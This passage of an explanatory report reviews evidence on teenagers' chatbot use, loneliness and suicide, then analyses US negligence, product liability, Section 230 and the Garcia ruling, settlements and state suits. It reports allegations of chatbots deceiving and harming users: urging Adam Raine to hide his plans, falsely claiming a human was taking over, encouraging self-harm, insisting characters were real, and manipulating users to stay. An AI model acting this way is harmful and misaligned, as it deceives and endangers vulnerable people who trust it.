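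*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty students (3%) wrote, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. About 63% of all respondents reported at least one positive outcome, such as feeling less anxious or handling a relationship better. Excluding the thirty students, 23% of respondents reported that Replika had encouraged their contact with other people, and 8% reported that it had replaced some of that contact.

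These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, particularly because the students gave them unprompted. They don't show how many lives Replika saved, because nobody knows what the thirty students would have done without it. The survey had no comparison group and included only adults who had used Replika for more than a month. It therefore missed people who felt worse and quit within weeks, as well as anyone who had died. The lawsuits have the opposite bias, since they leave out teenagers whom a chatbot helped.

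Replika was also a different product when Maples and colleagues collected their data in late 2021. It combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists. When users typed certain words about depression, suicide or abuse, it immediately referred them to crisis services. Its apparent success with these students is therefore weak evidence about the effects of a newer chatbot that stays in character when a user mentions suicide.

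### Longer studies of adults

Several studies that followed adults for months give some support to the idea that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, people who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who increased their use felt more isolated four months later.

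On a broader measure of social connection, Folk and Dunn found that feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but more chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. The measure of isolation that did suggest harm was a single question. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

Character.AI users are closer to the teenagers in the lawsuits. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of the platform, and 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later wellbeing. But people who were still heavily engaged a year later had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people in person. That reduced contact statistically explained most of the link between heavy engagement and lower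 wellbeing.

This fits the worry that chatbots displace friends, but there are other possible explanations. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside the later measures of chatbot use and wellbeing. Someone who had moved to a new city and lost touch with friends might report little contact, heavy chatbot use and low wellbeing. Almost 63% of the original participants had also dropped out, many because they had left the recruitment website. Those who used chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but such corrections can't establish what happened to the people who left.

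*AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, a summary by the Finnish research institute HIIT, describes a study that compared Replika users' Reddit posts with those of similar people over time. The Replika users' posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. HIIT calls the work one of the first long-term causal studies. The comparison is better than a simple survey, but it may not separate the app's effects from those of the events that led people to use it. In interviews from the same project, users often said they had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship. If two people had similar Reddit histories until one lost a parent and downloaded Replika, the effects of the bereavement would look like effects of the app.

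### What is known about adolescents

Very few studies have followed adolescents over time. In the mood and anxiety section of their September 2026 review, Nagata and colleagues call the long-term evidence on this age group "especially limited" and cite one longitudinal study, which used data from 2022. Nowhere in the review do they describe a trial that randomly assigned teenagers to use a consumer chatbot and then measured their mental health.

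*AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn of 2022. The share who met its definition of AI dependence rose from 17% to 24%. Adolescents who were more anxious or depressed in the spring were more dependent on AI by the autumn, but greater dependence in the spring did not predict more anxiety or depression in the autumn. Wanting to escape from problems and wanting company helped explain why distressed adolescents became dependent, but using AI for entertainment or practical tasks did not.

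This is the best evidence that troubled teenagers turn to AI more, and it comes from the right age group, but it is much weaker evidence that today's chatbots are harmless. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and Huang and colleagues counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI. A 13-year-old asking Siri for songs in 2022 was doing something quite different from one who now spends the evening confiding in a companion chatbot that remembers what she says. The two surveys were also only about half a year apart. More than 1,200 adolescents dropped out between them, and those who left differed slightly from those who stayed in anxiety, depression and AI dependence.

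Most other studies of young people measure them only once, but they suggest that the reason for using a chatbot matters more than the hours spent. Nagata and colleagues describe research in which young adults who used AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less so. The data cannot show whether the conversations caused this difference or whether it already existed between the people who sought them, but measuring screen time alone would miss it.

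What a chatbot writes may matter too. Nagata and colleagues cite research in which adolescents took more risks when an on-screen avatar encouraged them to, and fewer when it discouraged them. They also cite a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, of whom 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported such encouragement more often. These figures rely on the teenagers' own judgements of what the chatbot meant, and do not show how many were hurt as a result. But if even a small share of the 14.7% are right, harmful encouragement is far more common than the lawsuits alone suggest. Nagata and colleagues still conclude that current evidence does not show that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

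Effects may also depend on whom else a young person can talk to. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. Students with good support from people benefited more and were harmed less. If the same is true of younger teenagers, isolated teenagers, who most need company, would benefit least from chatbots.

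### What OpenAI's estimates show

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show possible heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Based on more than 800 million weekly users, the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* puts 0.15% at about 1.2 million people a week and 0.07% at about 560,000. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

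OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, because signs of crisis are rare and hard to detect. It gave no separate estimate for minors.

These numbers show how many people in need use ChatGPT, and they are large enough that OpenAI must plan for such users. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. A far higher proportion of people who call crisis lines are suicidal, and that is not evidence that calling made them so. Suicidal thoughts are also common among teenagers. In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), about one in five high school students had seriously considered suicide during the previous year.

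The figure for emotional attachment is closer to a measure of harm, because OpenAI looks for signs that attachment to the chatbot comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. But someone may have withdrawn from friends before growing attached to ChatGPT. OpenAI also estimated that its October update reduced poor replies about emotional reliance by about 80%, but this doesn't measure whether users became less dependent. The company could test that by giving a random group of users such an update a few weeks early and comparing them with everyone else.

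### How many suicides to expect if chatbots had no effect

So many teenagers use chatbots that many of those who die by suicide will have used one, whatever chatbots do. The CDC recorded about 1,950 suicides among Americans aged 14 to 18 in 2021, a rate of about 9 per 100,000. That year makes a useful baseline because neither ChatGPT nor Character.AI was open to the public yet. The rate implies a population of about 21.7 million. If 64% of them use chatbots, as Pew found for 13- to 17-year-olds, and chatbots have no effect on suicide, the expected number of deaths among users each year is:

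21.7 million × 0.64 × 9/100,000 ≈ 1,250

The same calculation works for narrower groups, using Pew's figures for each kind of use.

| Group | Share of teenagers | Suicides expected per year with no chatbot effect |
|---|---|---|
| Use any chatbot | 64% | About 1,250 |
| Use one daily | About 30% | About 585 |
| Use one for emotional support or advice | 12% | About 235 |
| Use Character.AI | At least 7% | At least 135 |

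These numbers are rough because the age ranges differ slightly and suicide rates change from year to year. NPR reported that nearly three-quarters of children have used a chatbot by age 13, and that share would raise the first figure to more than 1,400. The calculation also assumes that chatbot users have the same risk as everyone else, so the expected numbers are higher if troubled teenagers seek out chatbots. For example, if teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support had three times the risk of other teenagers for reasons unrelated to chatbots, they would account for 29% of the deaths, or about 565 a year instead of 235.

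The lawsuits described earlier concern five minors who died by suicide over about three years. That small number doesn't show that chatbots are safe, because a death is counted only if someone finds the conversations, the family contacts a lawyer, and the family is willing to go public. But even 500 suicides among chatbot users would not show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, because more than that would be expected even if chatbots had no effect. Researchers would have to find a higher suicide rate among users than among otherwise similar teenagers who did not use chatbots.

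National statistics are unlikely to reveal a modest effect. If chatbots raised the risk of suicide among teenage users by 1%, about 12 more teenagers would die each year, more than twice the number of suicides in those lawsuits. But chance alone typically moves the annual total of about 1,950 up or down by about 44 (its square root), so an increase of 12 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

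### Why an average cannot settle an individual case

An average effect of zero could also hide many deaths. If chatbots talked 60 teenagers a year out of suicide and contributed to the deaths of 60 others, the national total would stay the same. The thirty students in the Replika survey and the families in the lawsuits could then all be right about what happened to them. Penicillin also has opposite effects on different people. It saves far more people than it harms, but it can kill a patient who is allergic to it.

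Proof that chatbots harm teenagers on average would not show that a chatbot harmed a particular teenager. If chatbots raised the risk of suicide among users by 20%, then 100 of every 120 suicides among users would have been expected anyway. On the simplest assumptions, chatbots would be responsible for about one death in six, but the average would not show which ones. Courts have their own tests of causation, but they would still have to decide what caused one person's death.

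The conversations themselves are more useful evidence in such a case. A teenager who died may have had ChatGPT on his phone by chance, but chance doesn't explain why ChatGPT urged Adam Raine not to leave a sign of his plans for his family to find.

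## Does a chatbot company owe a young user a duty of care?

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed Sewell Setzer's mother to argue that the makers of Character.AI owed her son a duty of care. The judge had to assume her allegations were true, and the case settled before she had to prove them. Whether a similar claim could succeed at trial depends mainly on two bodies of law. Negligence concerns how carefully a company behaved, while strict product liability concerns how safe its product was, regardless of that care. Families usually rely on both. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents allege design defects and a failure to warn under each.

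A hypothetical case helps show how the two differ. A 15-year-old boy talks to a chatbot from ten at night until two in the morning and tells it five times that he wants to die. It replies with sympathy, twice mentions a crisis line, and carries on with the conversation. Nothing interrupts the session, and nobody at the company sees it. Before morning he seriously injures himself, and his parents sue.

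### Negligence

The parents would have to show that the company owed their son a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused his injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

A judge normally decides whether the company owed a duty of care. American law imposes no general duty to rescue, so a stranger who ignores a drowning man is usually not liable for his death. But someone whose own activity creates a foreseeable risk must take reasonable care to limit it. The parents would argue that the company created such a risk by designing a chatbot with a persona, a memory and a tendency to agree, and offering it to teenagers. The company would reply that the boy was already suicidal and that it had merely failed to save him.

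In California, the company could cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A 24-year-old man had killed himself after pastors counselled him, and the state's Supreme Court held that counsellors who weren't therapists had no duty to refer him to a professional. The company could reasonably ask why it should have a heavier duty than pastors who knew the man. However, the pastors weren't selling a product they had designed, and the man was an adult.

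The company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. In 1947, the judge Learned Hand suggested that it is careless to skip a precaution if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the loss. Suppose it costs $20 for a trained person to review a session like the boy's, and a life is worth $10 million, which is less than American agencies often assume. Review would be worth the money if it prevented more than one death per 500,000 such sessions.

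False alarms raise the cost. At the error rates in the earlier classifier example, reviewers would look at about 22 flagged messages for each genuine one. Review would then cost about $440 per genuine case and break even at one death in about 23,000 genuine cases. That is still a low threshold for teenagers who have said several times in one night that they want to die. Juries seldom make such calculations, and this one omits the loss of privacy and the chance that teenagers who expect a reviewer will stop confiding. But on these figures, expense alone would probably be a weak excuse.

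What the company knew also matters. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so it would struggle to argue that any such failure after that date was unforeseeable. Adam Raine's conversations took place before the admission, so his parents need other evidence of what the company knew.

Causation is likely to be the hardest thing for the parents to prove. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that it will be decisive. The parents must show that their son would probably not have been injured if the company had taken care. Statistics alone could rarely prove this, because chatbots would have caused most suicides among users only if they more than doubled the risk. No study of adolescents has shown an increase of that size, so the parents would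 depend on the transcript, its timing and what they knew of their son.

The boy's physical injury clearly counts as damage, but emotional dependence might not. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes *De Leon v. DraftKings*, in which a federal court dismissed claims that an online gambling company had designed its product to be addictive. The court held that New York's product liability law requires a physical injury. If a teenager lost sleep and friendships over a year of using a chatbot, their claim might fail for the same reason.

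### Strict product liability

Under strict liability, the parents must show that the chatbot is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. They don't have to prove that the company was careless. American courts use two main tests for a defective design, and which one applies varies by state.

Under the consumer-expectation test, which the Raines rely on, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. In the hypothetical, few parents who saw their son open a homework assistant would expect it to discuss suicide with him for four hours. But California courts reserve the test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, and a judge might doubt that anyone has settled expectations about a language model's three-hundredth reply.

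The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its benefits, taking into account the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. The test applies to the feature in dispute, so the general usefulness of chatbots wouldn't settle the matter. A company can keep homework help without a persona that continues a romance after a child has talked about dying. In California, once the parents showed that the design had contributed to the injury, the company would have to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Texas, where J.F.'s mother lives, requires the injured person to prove that a safer alternative existed.

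A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning about a danger the company knew of or should have discovered. A notice at the bottom of the screen that the chatbot can make mistakes wouldn't cover the risk that its safeguards may weaken over several hours of conversation. The parents would still have to show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. The boy might have ignored a warning at one in the morning, but his parents might have taken the phone out of his bedroom if they had been warned when he installed the app.

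### What would a safer design have been?

The parents' case would be stronger under either body of law if they could point to a practical design that would have protected their son. The simplest is a chatbot that ends the conversation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the Raines allege that OpenAI already used such technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This is good evidence that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but weaker evidence that it could tell when a teenager was in danger, which is harder to recognise than a request for song lyrics.

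Ending the chat could leave a suicidal boy alone in the middle of the night, feeling rejected again. It would be better for the chatbot to drop the persona after repeated disclosures, stop asking questions that prolong the story, keep crisis help on the screen and offer to connect him to a trained person, which it must actually be able to do. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes the lawsuit over Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died after a final four-hour exchange with ChatGPT. His family alleges that the chatbot falsely told him a human was taking over.

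For a 15-year-old, the company could also alert a parent, with an exception for children who say a parent is hurting them. OpenAI's parental alerts and Character.AI's crisis pop-up show that such features are possible. American courts generally don't accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, because doing so would discourage companies from making them. But courts may accept these improvements as evidence that a safer design was practical if the company claims it wasn't.

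### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied many of these principles to a chatbot. Sewell's mother, Megan Garcia, had sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants all asked Conway to dismiss the case. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes Character.AI's motion, which compared the case with failed lawsuits over music, films, television and video games. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, that its app was a service rather than a product, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty.

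On a motion like this, a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and considers only whether they could amount to a valid claim. Conway dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed, including the wrongful death claim.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Survived in part | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design |
| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control |
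| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity online with under-16s | Survived | Neither side argued in enough detail whether the chats fell under the law |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known the dangers |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Survived | Garcia alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed it |
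| Unjust enrichment | Survived | Access to the app may not have been adequate payment for Sewell's fees and data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and it was not directed at Garcia |

On product liability, Conway distinguished between an app and the ideas in it. Courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, so a reader usually can't bring a product liability claim over a dangerous idea in a book. But a Florida court had allowed a man to sue Lyft on the theory that its app distracted the driver who hit him, because that claim concerned the app's design. Conway similarly held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

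Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks or a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. She also objected to what the characters wrote about sex and suicide. Conway reasoned that even if those conversations themselves harmed Sewell, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

This distinction works well for age checks but less well for how a chatbot writes. A character's stammer is a design choice that reaches the user as words. Training a model to agree with people is also a design choice, and it affects only the ideas the model expresses. In the hypothetical, the lack of any interruption in four hours is clearly a design choice. A complaint that the chatbot's sympathy made death sound peaceful would be much harder to separate from the chatbot's words.

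On negligence, Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of Sewell, which is the usual basis in Florida for a duty to prevent someone's suicide. She argued that control over the app was enough, but Conway found that she had cited no authority for this. Conway relied instead on a broader Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk must take care if they can control it. Garcia had alleged in detail that the companies knew of the dangers. The broader rule could protect a great many chatbot users, almost none of whom would be covered by a duty based on custody.

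Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI and had knowingly assisted its makers. Conway's finding on Google's knowledge relied on allegations that Google staff had studied the dangers of an earlier chatbot model. The law professor Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a court at this stage can't consider evidence of what Google later did to correct the problem. The same limit applied to any evidence Character.AI might have offered about its safety work.

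Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, said the decision "sets a new precedent", as Brittain reported for Reuters. Other judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow a federal trial judge's ruling. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, describes the ruling as confirming that courts are extending design-based analysis from social media to AI. One decision about unproven facts is limited support for that conclusion. Because the case settled, no jury tested Garcia's allegations and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

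### Are a chatbot's replies protected speech?

Conway accepted that the companies could rely on their users' right to receive speech, and compared them to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that Character.AI's output was speech. The companies had likened its characters to those in video games without explaining why text from a language model is expressive. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it relies on an AI tool to determine which posts are hateful. The companies could have raised the argument again later in the case, but they settled.

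They had a better argument than this outcome suggests. If the right belongs to the reader, it isn't obvious why it should depend on whether a human meant to express something. A law that stopped chatbots from criticising the government would restrict what people can read, whoever or whatever wrote the criticism.

Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, some claims could survive. ABA Journal reports that Character.AI compared its case to a 1980s lawsuit in which parents blamed Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" for their son's suicide. But a chatbot produces each reply for one user, sometimes just after he has written that he wants to die, while Osbourne recorded one song for everyone and couldn't know who was listening. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court rejected Michelle Carter's free speech defence and upheld her manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend by phone to kill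 himself when she was 17. A claim that a chatbot failed to suggest a break or refer a user to crisis help also doesn't depend on banning any particular idea, although courts have sometimes treated age checks as a burden on speech.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for "speaking or publishing third-party content", as a California court put it in *Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike* (2024). A chatbot company has a weaker claim to this protection than a social network sued over a user's post, because the company's own model generates the replies. The company might argue that the model recombines other people's writing, or that users wrote the characters. Garcia responded to the second argument that even user-made characters rely mainly on Character.AI's programming and training data.

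Conway's order in *Garcia* never mentions Section 230, so it doesn't support the statement in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The clearest recent rulings concern social media. In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the California Superior Court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence against K.G.M., a young user who blamed its platform for harming her. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that Kuhl sent three such cases to trial. In February 2026, another California judge tentatively ruled that TikTok must face the state's claims about its addictive features (Bloomberg Law, *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026).

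Kuhl distinguishes harm caused by a platform's design or operation from harm caused merely by hosting someone else's content. Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, quotes Kuhl's view that the immunity applies only if a plaintiff seeks to hold the company liable "for allowing that content to exist". A survey by the law firm Quinn Emanuel likewise finds that Section 230 is still a strong defence against claims that treat a service as a publisher, while claims about design have sometimes gone ahead. In one of its examples, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed.

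The distinction has critics. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, "vigorously" disagreed with the 2023 rulings that let the social media cases proceed and wondered whether they would survive appeal. But a reversal might not help chatbot companies much, because the boy in the hypothetical read nothing that another user had posted, whereas an addictive feed would be harmless without other people's posts.

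### The user's own actions

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and a death. They made exceptions for people in custody and people whose mental state the defendant had caused. The families' main reply is that a suicide can't excuse a company that should have guarded against it. A jailer who ignores a prisoner's threats of suicide can't defend himself by pointing out that the prisoner carried them out. The comparison is strongest when someone has repeatedly disclosed suicidal thoughts, as the boy in the hypothetical did, and much weaker when a teenager has only asked about algebra.

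OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of use has two problems. First, minors can usually cancel their contracts, and Garcia cancelled any that Sewell had made with Character.AI. Conway allowed the unjust enrichment claim partly because the existence of a contract was in dispute, but didn't decide how the terms affected the other claims. Second, product liability covers foreseeable misuse. A rule against discussing suicide won't stop suicidal teenagers from doing so, and a company that writes one has evidently foreseen that users might discuss it.

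A disclaimer can still help a company. The ABA Journal describes a radio host who sued OpenAI over false statements about him and lost, partly because the company had warned users that ChatGPT's output could be wrong. A reader who knows this can check a claim before believing it, but a boy in crisis can't protect himself in the same way. Courts also judge a child's carelessness by what they would expect of a child of similar age, though many states let a jury reduce the damages if it finds the injured person partly responsible.

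### No duty to control or warn

OpenAI has used this defence in cases about violence against others. When a woman sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts usually impose a duty to protect strangers from a dangerous person only on those who have a special relationship with that person. In the best-known example, *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens.

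The defence is harder to sustain when a company has already noticed the danger. In lawsuits reported by Michigan Public (2026), families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but didn't tell the authorities. If liability depended only on what a company knew, a company could protect itself by not looking for dangers. Negligence law reduces that incentive by also covering dangers a reasonable company would have found.

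A suicidal teenager's case is simpler in one respect, because he is the company's own user. The company can help him without identifying a victim or calling the police. It can also change the model, add a break or suspend the account. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), a San Francisco judge temporarily ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to keep an alleged stalker's account locked. The order didn't find OpenAI liable, but it shows the kind of control a company has over someone's use of its chatbot.

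A company might also argue that it didn't control what the model wrote, but California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, rules out one version of this argument. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), in *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, explain that a business that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid blame by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The business isn't automatically liable, and it can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. In the hypothetical, the company could argue that the boy would have hurt himself anyway, but not that the chatbot alone was responsible.

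### Product or service?

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in court filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If judges accept this description, the families could lose their strict liability claims. According to the University of Minnesota article, courts have usually treated software as a service, and the traditional examples of products are physical things such as cars and chairs. The families reply that a chatbot company, like a manufacturer, designs something once and distributes it to millions of people, and that the company is better able than any user to find and fix a defect.

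Judges in the social media cases have disagreed about whether platforms are products. Judge Kuhl ruled in 2023 that they were not, but let the young users sue for negligence. That year, a federal court in California examined the platforms' functions separately and found that some were similar enough to physical products to be treated as products. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* reports that a jury has since applied "product liability logic" to the design of algorithms. However, a negligence verdict can also depend on a company's design choices, even if no one has decided that the platform is a product.

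Whether OpenAI owes young ChatGPT users a duty of care remained an open question in December 2026. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Murphy (2026) ordered in February that the California state lawsuits against OpenAI, including those of the Raine and Lacey families, be coordinated. By 1 December, 33 of them were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central issue. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to put aside another case despite its overlap with a state lawsuit, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. That ruling concerned where the claims could proceed, not whether OpenAI owed a duty.

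Calling ChatGPT a service wouldn't free OpenAI of all responsibility for it, since doctors and lawyers provide services and owe their clients a duty of care. Epstein Becker Green describes a lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a service provider and accuses it of practising law without a licence. The families could still pursue negligence claims if ChatGPT were a service, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, so its internal records would matter more.

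### A general duty, fixed rules or a duty of loyalty

Courts develop a general duty of care one case at a time, usually after someone has been hurt. The duty can cover features nobody had thought of when the law was written. If a company stopped having its chatbot plead with teenagers not to leave and found some new way to hold their attention, it would still have to take reasonable care. But the company may not learn what counts as reasonable until a jury decides. Faced with that uncertainty, it might exclude all minors or make its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness, which could harm teenagers who benefit from talking.

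With fixed rules, companies know in advance what they must do, and a regulator or family can more easily check whether they did it. But a company can follow the rules and still fail to prevent harm. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind known minors every three hours that they are not human and to encourage a break. In the hypothetical, the boy would see one reminder, at one in the morning, and could then continue for another hour. SB 243 also requires a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, but the protocol may not work. Courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as a minimum rather than a complete defence, so a general duty of care can apply alongside fixed rules.

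AB 1064, which California's governor vetoed in 2025, was closer to a general standard. According to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, it would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of specified harms, such as encouraging self-harm or putting engagement ahead of preventing the other harms. The governor thought restrictions this broad might unintentionally ban minors from using the chatbots at all. California's legislators have also removed a general duty of care from a chatbot bill.

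Some legal scholars have proposed a duty of loyalty for technology companies. Jack Balkin has compared companies that hold personal data to doctors and lawyers, who must not use what they learn against their clients. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have argued that companies should not design products that conflict with the interests of the people who trust them. A duty of care requires a company to avoid careless harm, while a duty of loyalty would forbid it from putting its own gain ahead of the user's interests. A company whose chatbot pleads with a lonely girl to stay because this improves retention might breach a duty of loyalty even if nobody could prove that she was hurt.

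Lina Khan and David Pozen object that such a duty would conflict with what directors owe shareholders, especially where the business depends on holding people's attention. That may be a reason to write the duty into law, since directors must obey the law even when it reduces profits. It is harder to decide what loyalty requires when a teenager wants to keep talking. His wishes, his parents' wishes and his long-term interests may all differ, and a company that claims to know his interests best could use that claim to justify collecting more information about him.

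## What have lawsuits and investigations achieved so far?

Lawsuits over chatbots and minors have led to settlements and put pressure on companies to change their products, but they have not yet produced a verdict on whether a chatbot caused a teenager's death. Several states are now suing on grounds that don't require them to prove that a chatbot caused a death. Character.AI, the first company that families sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and is selling its business.

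### The January 2026 settlements

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle suits by several families, including those of Sewell Setzer and the Texas children. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed no details and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. Lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment. The public therefore doesn't know how much the companies agreed to pay, how they divided the cost, or whether they promised to change anything.

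A settlement is weak evidence of fault. At trial, Character.AI would have faced a jury that had read a dead 14-year-old's messages, and Google would have had to answer questions about the $2.7 billion deal that brought Character.AI's founders back to it. Either company might have settled to avoid that even if it expected to win. A settlement also binds only the people who sign it, so the next family has no ruling to rely on. The main loss to the public is the evidence a trial could have revealed about what Character.AI knew about its young users and what the rest of the transcripts contained.

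The most visible change to the product came before the settlements, when Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s and introduce a new age-verification system. Lawsuits were mounting and regulators were investigating at the time, so the families can reasonably claim part of the credit. But their lawyers worried about how a sudden cutoff would affect teenagers who had become dependent on the chatbots. One of the New York claims concerned a girl who attempted suicide after losing access.

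### The California cases against OpenAI

OpenAI has not settled the main group of cases against it, which California courts have combined as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Coordination puts similar suits from different counties before one judge, who can resolve their shared legal arguments together. Unlike members of a class action, each family keeps its own case and must prove what happened to its child. A ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could still affect all the families, including the Raines.

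The group of lawsuits is still growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight by states and five by private plaintiffs. Tech Justice Law and other firms filed four of the private suits in San Francisco and expect them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns the death of Mathias Habib. In two others, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

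Tech Justice Law lists the claims in the Habib, Hill and Works suits as product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy, manslaughter, wrongful death, and deliberately aiding and encouraging suicide. The manslaughter claim is surprising because a private lawsuit can't convict anyone of a crime. The lawyers may be relying on a rule that lets a plaintiff use the breach of a criminal law as evidence of negligence, though they would still have to link the breach to the injury.

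The fifth private suit is a proposed class action that a mother and her two children brought in federal court over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. Thousands of children could share that complaint, because the company may have handled their data in much the same way. Families could hardly combine claims about suicide this way, because the circumstances of each death differ.

### How the states avoid proving who caused a death

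On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly claim that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was harmful. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. Kentucky's January suit against Character.AI likewise relies on consumer protection and data privacy laws.

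In a typical deception case, a state must show that a company made a claim likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that matters to them. OpenAI rated its app 12+ or 13+, and the states cite that rating as part of a false appearance of safety. A parent who sees the rating may let a 13-year-old install the app. If the rating was misleading, the state may be able to win even if that child came to no harm. The state doesn't have to show that ChatGPT, rather than bullying or an existing illness, caused anyone's death.

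| Claim | What the plaintiff must generally prove | Must a chatbot have caused a particular injury? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful death | The company's fault or defective product caused the death | Yes |
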